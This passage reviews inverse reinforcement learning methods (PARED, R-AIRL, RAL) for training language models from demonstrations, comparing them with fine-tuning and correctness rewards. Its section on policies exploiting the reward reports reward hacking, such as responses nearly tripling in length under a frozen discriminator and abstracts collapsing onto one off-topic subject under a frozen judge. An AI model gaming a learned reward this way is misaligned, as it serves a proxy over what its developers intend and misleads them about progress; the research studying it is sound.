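Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give the discriminator eight features of the whole response: its length, five topic proportions, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model. Their system, PARED, fits a logistic regression to these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, to estimate the probability D that a response came from the expert. The reward is log D. When expert and policy responses have equal weight, the discriminator can do no better than chance if and only if the two sets of responses have the same average for each of the 44 terms. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.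 Its coefficients can also be read by a person.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which scores the expert's written reasoning. Its discriminator is a language model that scores the text at the last token, at every fifteenth token or at every token. A discriminator that only separated expert from policy could rely on style, so the good examples include the policy's own attempts that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer and expert reasoning with deliberate errors. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL, but D lacks the special form that lets AIRL separate the reward from the policy.

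Comparing answers with the expert's provides much of the benefit of an answer checker. In a test on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 31 per cent without this comparison and 56 per cent with it.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) uses demonstrations that contain only final answers. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the policy reasons before it answers, and a second language model, the judge, receives only the prompt and the answer. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference answer, or zero if the response is badly formatted.

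RAL's demonstrations omit the expert's reasoning, which makes up most of the expert's actions. The likelihood of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could precede it, and ordinary fine-tuning on the answers does not calculate this sum. Learning a reward is therefore not equivalent to fine-tuning here, and a learned reward can be useful even if it is no simpler than the policy.

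### Comparisons with fine-tuning

PARED's main test used 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, to train the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
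| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, with expert responses preferred | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED worked best as a second stage after fine-tuning, although its 95 per cent interval there overlaps DPO's. The comparison with maximising the scores suggests that learning the feature weights from the demonstrations helps. However, on another model, Gemma 3 4B, maximising the scores after fine-tuning reached 75.9 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for PARED.

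Feature matching does not explain PARED's best result. Training Qwen from the original model reduced the measured distance between its features and those of the demonstrations by about 69 per cent. Training from the fine-tuned model increased that distance, yet produced a higher win rate.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on each of three sets of questions. Judging only at the last token gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but by less than two points in four of those seven. The largest gains were in school mathematics, where accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 70.1 to 85.8 per cent. Rewarding correct answers directly outperformed every version of R-AIRL in all nine cases.

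RAL matched or beat a reward for correct answers on three tasks when the judge was large enough. In one of them, the model edits a program so that it combines given numbers to reach a target. In another, the model converts a text code for a molecule into a chemical formula.

| Task | Fine-tuning on answers | Reward for correct answers | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
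| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Reaching a target number in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Finding a molecule's formula | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning on only the final products gives the model no examples of the intermediate steps, which probably explains its failure at multiplication. Fine-tuning did best on the chemistry task, where reasoning may matter less. RAL's advantage there over the correctness reward may come from near misses. If every sampled answer is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, while the judge can still rate some above others. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the correctness reward, and report each method's best score on held-out questions during training. Someone without an answer checker could not choose the stopping point that way.

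They also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals from their titles, a task with no answer checker. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and had to say which was generated. Biomedical researchers chose wrongly 55 per cent of the time for RAL, 44 per cent for the same model before training, and between 21 and 37 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Five language models acting as evaluators made fewer mistakes, choosing wrongly 35 per cent of the time for RAL and at most 4 per cent for the other models. The test measures resemblance to real abstracts, not scientific merit. The model was given only the title, so any preliminary findings it described were invented.

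### Using the reward again

A learned reward can also score responses without further training, which is the only use Kim and colleagues tested in their tool-use experiment. With R-AIRL, picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from a reward that had failed in training, and the result was still worse than fine-tuning. The rewards also improved the choice among a fine-tuned model's answers in all 18 combinations of reward model and task, including tasks the reward had not been trained on.

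PARED's reward gave a smaller benefit. The response it chose from 16 beat a random one 58.2 per cent of the time. For this test, Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator against responses from the model whose outputs it would rank. A discriminator from perfectly successful adversarial training would be useless for ranking, because the policy's responses would look just like the expert's. R-AIRL is less prone to this problem because it treats wrong answers as bad examples, however closely their style resembles the expert's.

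Fanconi and colleagues also used the reward to locate errors. They changed one operator or number in correct reasoning and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With Llama 3.1 8B, this drop was within one token of the change 65.8 per cent of the time, 53.7 percentage points above chance. However, the discriminator was trained on similar alterations, so natural errors would be a harder test.

The expert's behaviour alone could not have located these errors, because of potential shaping. Suppose one reward gives a correct solution 1 at its last token and an incorrect solution 0. Another reward could give every solution 1 at its first token and subtract 1 at the first wrong step. Both give every complete solution the same total, so both lead to the same policy. Any information about individual steps must come from another source, such as the deliberately altered reasoning.

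### When the policy exploits the reward

A discriminator trained against one policy can be badly wrong about responses that neither that policy nor the expert would produce. Even when the learned reward favours the right behaviour, optimising it can overshoot the expert. The dawdling two-room expert, for instance, seems to prefer B when compared with a learner that never leaves A. But the expert's discounted time in B is 8.18, while a policy that maximises this time reaches 9. Refitting the reward to the new policy would correct the overshoot.

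Wiliński and colleagues produced a larger failure by freezing PARED's discriminator after its first fit. Its coefficients on length were positive, and the fine-tuned model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, expert responses scored higher than the policy's in only 7.6 per cent of pairs. The win rate against the original model was 58.1 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent under regular refitting, which kept responses near 648 tokens.

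Removing length from the features worked almost as well. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the win rate was 83.7 per cent with a frozen discriminator and 84.6 per cent with refitting. Starting from the original model, removing length raised PARED's win rate from 72.1 to 84.6 per cent. Readable features helped here because the researchers could see what the policy was exploiting, but they don't help with anything the features miss. PARED gives two responses with the same values on all eight features the same reward, even if one contains a false statement that the scoring model overlooked.

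Bou and colleagues saw a different kind of exploitation when they rewarded a model for writing research abstracts that a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified as real. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, even though the judge had the information that the real abstracts were biomedical. With RAL's co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and remained varied. This comparison does not isolate the effect of co-training, because the frozen judge was also a different model, was not trained on the reference abstracts and gave only a yes-or-no reward. PARED's comparison is cleaner because its two versions differed only in the refitting.

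RAL skips some judge updates when the judge is already too accurate, and penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point. For the grant abstracts, RAL also trained the judge on old outputs, so that it would still detect the policy's earlier tricks, and averaged the judge's weights over time. The judge continued to recognise old outputs, but its accuracy on new ones repeatedly fell and recovered, and the policy's performance also fluctuated.

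R-AIRL is most vulnerable when it scores every token. This version reached only 38.4 per cent accuracy on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. Fanconi and colleagues attribute such failures to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, and warn that the learned reward can rise without a gain in accuracy. They limited extreme rewards, kept old examples and updated the discriminator three times for each policy update. Changing the reward limits made little difference in their tests. They also kept the version of each model that was most accurate on validation questions. This selection requires known answers and can hide a later decline.

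### Which earlier guarantees apply

The failures that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions do not arise in language models, because tokens are discrete. Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning suits this setting better, but its fast rate requires a deterministic expert, and people answer the same prompt in different ways. The bound also assumes that the model class contains the expert and that training finds the best fit. Zeng and colleagues note that exact fitting is impossible for non-convex classes, such as neural networks, and know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

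Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate requires a reward that is linear in fixed features. R-AIRL and RAL don't meet this requirement because they use neural networks whose features change during training. PARED comes closer because its discriminator's score, before conversion to a probability, is linear in 44 terms. However, its reward, log D, is not linear in those terms, and PARED minimises a classification loss instead of the min-max loss. If no reward in the class fully explains the expert's behaviour, more demonstrations only bring the learner closer to the best reward in that class.

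Like Chen and colleagues' R-distance, the min-max objective directly limits the performance gap if the true reward is in the reward class. For a linear method with PARED's 44 features, that condition would require that what people want from a response depends only on a weighted sum of those features.

Chen and colleagues' bound gets looser as the class of rewards gets richer, yet larger judges worked better in RAL. These findings are compatible because the bound covers the worst case, and a large pretrained model may still learn a simple rule. Swamy and colleagues' explanation relies on large networks doing this.

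The theorems about transfer to new dynamics have little bearing on plain text, where appending a token always works the same way. The prompt changes instead, and R-AIRL's success in ranking answers to other kinds of question is evidence that its reward generalises to new prompts, but does not guarantee it. If a model calls tools or talks to a user, the text also includes replies the model did not choose. Transitions are then random, so maximum likelihood and min-max IRL can learn different rewards from the same demonstrations.
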